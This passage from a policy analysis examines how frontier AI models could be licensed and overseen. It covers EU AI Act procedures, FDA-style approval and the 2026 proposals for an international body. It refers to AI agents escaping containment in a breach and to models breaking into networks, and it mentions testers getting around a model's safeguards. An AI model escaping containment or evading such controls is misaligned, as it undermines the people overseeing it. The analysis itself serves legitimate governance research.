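The idea of licensing software like drugs is older than today's chatbots. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep unacceptably dangerous algorithms off the market until their developers had shown them to be safe. He argued that courts and criminal law would deal badly with harms that are hard to foresee and hard to trace to anyone. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw those licences.

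Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop developed the idea in more detail in *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They studied how the FDA oversees drugs and medical devices, and recommended that developers of the most advanced models should have to prove safety to a regulator with direct access to the models. They also recommended mandatory industry fees, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on the companies they were testing, and several approval points during development. The approval points matter because a single approval before sale would not have applied to the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. Medicines law also requires earlier approvals, since a company needs permission for trials in patients long before it applies to sell the drug.

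The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a well-known history of the FDA, is more doubtful. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which he wrote with Carson Ezell, argues that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, because nobody knows the possible harms well enough to put probabilities on them, the risks can spread beyond the user, and many companies share responsibility for the finished product. They thought regulators should first learn from lighter forms of regulation and develop better tests.

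In 2023, Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford similarly warned that licensing, registration, disclosure and auditing might each be technically or institutionally hard to carry out, and that aims such as safety and competition can conflict. A licence costs a large company relatively little but could keep smaller ones out. This concern matters less for models above 10^25 FLOP than for AI in general, because few small companies can afford to train such models.

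The objections about testing seem the strongest to me. Without agreed tests, an authority couldn't give good reasons for refusing a model or approve one with any confidence, and its approval might make customers trust the model more than the evidence justified. But these objections mainly count against giving the AI Office a power of approval now. They don't apply to publishing its assessments, explaining why it rejects its experts' advice or choosing the evaluators itself.

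Carpenter and Ezell also point out that a regulator must be able to define the product it approves. For lecanemab, the product is an antibody at a stated dose for a stated group of patients. For Astra, it could be the trained model, the version with its hacking features blocked, or an agent that a customer builds on either, and a regulator may learn little about the others by testing one.

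## What the cases share, and what an international body could take from them

Five EU procedures, from the notification of training compute to the approval of a medicine, run through the European Commission. They differ in how much it knows when it acts and in what happens afterwards:

| | Compute notification | Designation below the threshold | Panel alert | Platform designation | Medicine approval |
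|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The provider | The Commission | 31 of the 60 panel members | The platform, by reporting its figures | The company, by applying |
| Who decides | Nobody, unless the provider submits a rebuttal | The Commission | The AI Office | The Commission | The Commission, after an expert opinion and a vote by member states |
| Evidence | The provider's compute estimate | The Annex XIII criteria, mostly the provider's data | Members' own tests and public information | User numbers and, for gatekeepers, turnover or market value | Trials and factory data that national assessors check |
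| Speed | Two weeks for the provider, no limit for the Commission | No limit | Two weeks from a complete alert | Two months for TikTok | 27 months for lecanemab |
| Who can challenge it | The provider, by rebuttal and then in court | The provider, in court or after six months | Nobody, until a decision follows | The company, in court | The company, by re-examination and then in court |
| What follows | Article 55 duties | Article 55 duties | Perhaps an information request | Extra duties | Permission to sell, or a refusal |

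In almost every case the company holds most of the evidence. Outside experts advise on alerts and medicines, the Commission decides, and the EU courts can review the decision. Governments that wanted to decide together about AI capabilities could copy how these procedures gather evidence, but not the Commission or the Court of Justice, because no institution has comparable authority over all of them.

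The procedures differ most in how much regulators check the company's evidence. National assessors review the data on a medicine, and the Commission recalculated Stripchat's user numbers, but the AI Office doesn't have to test a systemic-risk model.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also publishes its reasoning, so foreign regulators can rely on it, but the AI Office doesn't have to publish its own.

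AI providers report unusually early, sometimes before training starts, but they report only a compute figure then. The Commission gets a model's test results around the day of release, whereas EMA's committee sees a drug's trial results many months before the drug goes on sale.

Only the medicine procedure can end in a refusal. That may matter less than expected for an international body, which would need a reliable finding from the EU. Governments could then decide how to respond.

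### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a short declaration (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories want companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

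The declaration was signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a notice in Finnish from the President of the Republic of Finland. dpa-AFX counted 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and so did Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. At launch, the signatories included leaders from only eight of the EU's 27 member states, and neither France nor Britain had signed. The US and China did not sign either, according to SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, a South Korean report.

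The phrase about thresholds comes from the signatories, though the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, repeated it when he welcomed the declaration. The signatories don't say which capabilities they mean, who would establish that a model has them, or what governments would do once they met.

They also left the form of the institution open. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN system, but he doesn't want people to reject the idea just because it involves the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes that the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency will take it up, since those groups are more focused. The UN already has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which holds its second session in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally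 published*. Much of its first session was about access to AI and the skills to use it. Because the Dialogue meets only occasionally, it would be poorly suited to dealing with a model that had just crossed a threshold.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body in mid-September, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He wants to model it on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and which he later chaired. No founding text appears to be public, and accounts of the proposed body's powers vary. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international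 AI regulator* describes a body that would regulate testing and model release and handle incident reports.

The FSB monitors the financial system and makes recommendations, while national supervisors inspect the banks. An AI safety board that tested models itself would need far more staff and legal power than the FSB, which it is supposed to resemble. *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon called the project more urgent but didn't confirm that it would go ahead.

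On 13 October, a group of scientists published an open letter about containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, 463 people from 34 countries signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want companies to keep models with hacking skills off outside networks by default. They also want an international body to set standards for connecting such models more safely and to keep a record of containment failures, which it would eventually make public. Because the body would respond to incidents, it wouldn't need an agreed measure of capability.

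Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. He may be right, but a containment standard is meant to improve engineering, so his argument is a stronger objection to the declaration than to the letter.

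The EU doesn't appear to have published a design of its own. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in November that it was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to the Financial Times article that Uuk summarises, Brussels hoped for an easier agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss global governance with Congress but expected it to take time. The hope for an easier agreement seems weakly founded, because Congress can pass laws on AI but can't negotiate an international agreement on the president's behalf.

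*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. A pledge to share warnings could start working before any institution exists, but it relies on companies to decide when a warning is due.

### The American objections

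The American government opposes global governance of AI. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected it in any form, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026). In September, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejects any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

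There is a reasonable case for the American position. Most of the companies that such a body would supervise are American, and few of the countries that signed the declaration have a developer of comparable size, so strict rules would burden them little. Any member government could leak the body's files on the abilities and weaknesses of American models. Strict rules could also hold back the companies that obey them. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made a similar point in Dublin in October, warning that outside reviews mustn't leave developers behind people with malicious aims, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*.

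Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, worries that a few companies in Silicon Valley will set the standard and shut out their competitors. An international body that adopted the largest companies' own risk tiers as its thresholds would be open to this objection.

The US accepts some testing of AI models. It reviewed GPT-6 Astra before the release, and six companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures in September. On 11 October the administration lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Washington may therefore accept tests by an ally's institute even if it refuses to recognise an international authority. Canada and the EU would probably find it easier to achieve a network of national institutes that run the same tests than an IAEA for AI.

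### One model on its way to an international meeting

Suppose the institution in the declaration exists by early 2027, and its members have agreed to meet when a model can break into well-defended networks without human help. The company with the 60-day training run has signed the Code of Practice. No agents escape this time, but on 10 May the company's testers find that the finished model can break into such networks on its own.

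| Date in 2027 | Event | What the AI Office learns |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The company notifies the Commission | The model will take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 23 April | Training ends | Nothing |
| 10 May | Testers discover the hacking ability | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |
| 8 July | The company shares its latest safety framework | How the company defines its risk tiers |
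| 15 July | The company releases the model with hacking features blocked | The test results, in the model report |

The AI Office has known about the model for five months but learns of the hacking ability 66 days after the company did. If the company gets permission to send its full report late, the details might not arrive until 5 August.

Suppose the AI Office then wants to check the result. It has to consult the AI Board, appoint experts and arrange access to the model, so ten weeks would be quick. At that pace it finishes on 23 September, and the Commission informs the international body the same day. If governments need two weeks to assemble, they meet on 7 October, five months after the discovery and 12 weeks after customers started using the model.

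Legislators could shorten this by treating a dangerous test result like a compute estimate and giving the provider two weeks to report it. The AI Office would then learn of the result by 24 May, seven weeks before the release. It would also need the power to evaluate a model that isn't on the market yet.

The scientific panel couldn't speed things up much. Its members can't test the model before release, and the public version refuses hacking requests, so they would have to get around its safeguards before they could show what the model can do.

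### What the EU could hand over

By October 2027, the Commission would have a useful file on the model, but it couldn't share all of it:

| Document | What other governments would learn | Could the Commission share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute notification | The size of the training run | Perhaps the total, but not the details of the training method |
| Safety framework | How the company defines its risk tiers | Yes, in the version the company publishes |
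| Model report | Test results, safeguards and the company's reasons for the release | Probably only the main conclusions |
| Incident reports | What went wrong in testing or use | A warning, but not details that could harm an investigation |
| The AI Office's own evaluation | Whether the company's result holds up | The result, but the tests only in confidence |

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and information whose release would harm investigations, public security or national security. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries if it has an agreement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

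Read literally, Article 78 wouldn't let the Commission send the confidential parts of the file to an international body, because such a body isn't a regulatory authority of another country. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers, so it might not qualify either.

The Commission could get around some of this. Article 78 doesn't restrict its right to issue warnings across borders, so it could tell the body that a named model had crossed the threshold and keep the evidence. A company could agree to share its own secrets. The EU could also join the body by a treaty, which would take precedence over the AI Act. But the FSB has no founding treaty, so a board modelled on it wouldn't have that precedence.

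Some of the file should stay secret in any case. A record of how a model broke into a hospital network also shows how to do it again, and some governments at the meeting would use it for attack rather than defence.

A bare warning would leave the other governments with questions. They would want to know:

- whether the AI Office tested the version that customers use or one without safeguards;
- whether another laboratory would get the same result;
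- how competing models do on the same test, including models that nobody sells in Europe.

American officials might also suspect the Commission of treating a competitor of France's Mistral more harshly than Mistral. Appointing foreign experts to the evaluation would help a little. The scientific panel already includes some foreign experts, but they serve as individuals and couldn't pass confidential results to their governments.

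The EU has dealt with a similar problem with nuclear material. Inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy community, check that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA uses Euratom's findings but verifies them, partly with its own measurements. For AI, an international body could start from the Commission's file and have two or three national institutes repeat the most important test. The institutes would need access to the model, but the Commission can demand access only for its own evaluations.

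Even a perfect hand-over wouldn't stop our company from selling the model or training the next one, because it can do both while carrying out the duties that come with systemic-risk status. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to restrict or withdraw a model, but only on the EU market. According to SBS, the leaders who signed the declaration didn't ask for a pause in development. Each government at the October meeting would have to act under its own laws, and many have no suitable ones.

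### The EU procedure as a prototype

The early notification is the part most worth copying. A company that commits its chips to a large training run can calculate the compute in an afternoon, with a formula that works the same way in every country, and the figure reveals little confidential information. If governments received these notifications from every developer, they would know roughly when to expect the next very large models and could prepare their tests in time.

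After that, the EU procedure is slow, and an international meeting would add weeks. An agreement would need deadlines for the authorities as well as for companies.

Classification would also make a poor trigger for meetings. Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, most of them far less dangerous than Astra. If governments met for every such model, they would soon send junior officials. Yet the trigger would miss capable models that a company distilled to below the threshold, kept for its own research or built for an army.

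The trigger would have to be a test for the ability governments fear. The closest equivalent in the EU system is the risk tiers that each provider defines, but OpenAI and Anthropic define theirs differently. Governments would have to agree on one definition and one set of secret tests.

Other governments also have reason to doubt the Commission's neutrality, because it chooses the scientific panel, decides whether to act on the panel's alerts and negotiates the EU's trade deals. The UN's scientific panel would look more neutral, since its 40 members come from every region, but it has no right to test models or see company documents. An expert group with the UN panel's membership and the AI Office's access would be better than either body, though governments of countries with large developers would have to agree to that access.

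A company that disagrees with the Commission can go to the EU courts in Luxembourg, although most of the platform cases took more than two years. It couldn't sue an international body there. This caused trouble after the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a sanctions list in 2001 and the EU froze his assets. The Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him in 2008, partly because nobody had told him what the evidence was. A year later, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests to be taken off the list.

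Much of the evidence would come from an AI company's own tests, so the company would already know it. The company wouldn't know the results of secret government tests, and EU judges could annul a Commission measure based on those results if the company hadn't had a fair chance to reply. The international body would need an independent reviewer who could see the secret material, hear the company and decide within weeks.

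Governments may also disagree with each other, and the FSB shows how they can handle this without a court. Every year it publishes a list of about 30 banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system. National supervisors collect the data, a common formula produces a score for each bank, and each country applies stricter rules to its own banks. Nobody can force a country to cooperate, but the formula is public, so a government can't easily protect a favoured bank without others noticing.

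This could work for AI if governments agreed on the tests. AI would be a little harder to assess than banks, which have audited accounts and supervisors who know them well. A yearly cycle would also be much too slow. The most useful addition would be the EMA's rule on scientific disputes, which would require two institutes with different results from the same model to resolve the difference or explain it publicly.

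### Whether the Act is enough

Virkkunen told Reuters in October that the AI Act is sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems, CNA reports. A few days later in Dublin, she said that companies weren't investing enough time and resources in testing their models, according to The Straits Times. Both statements can be true if the law is adequate and the companies aren't complying with it. The Commission has been able to enforce the law against them only since August.

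The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the groups behind November's open letter to EU leaders, are less confident because the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these declarations and the Commission to use all the powers it already has, so their complaint is more about capacity than the text of the law. They do go further than Virkkunen internationally by asking the EU to back Canada's board.

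The Commission's chief scientific advisers and ethics experts took a similar position on 16 November, in a joint statement included in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They call for effective enforcement of the Act, and for Europe to become able to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. They also recommend stronger testing for deployments that would be hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's parameters.

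Virkkunen's claim is strongest for a model on the EU market. It is weaker for the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach, which the Act may cover only under a Commission official's generous reading, and it cannot be right for a model that nobody offers in the EU. She seems to accept these limits, since she has warned that such incidents are often international and wants global rules.

The letter's argument on verification is the stronger one. By early December 2026, the Commission hadn't announced an evaluation of any model, so other governments had no example by which to judge whether the Commission could catch a provider that misreported its results.
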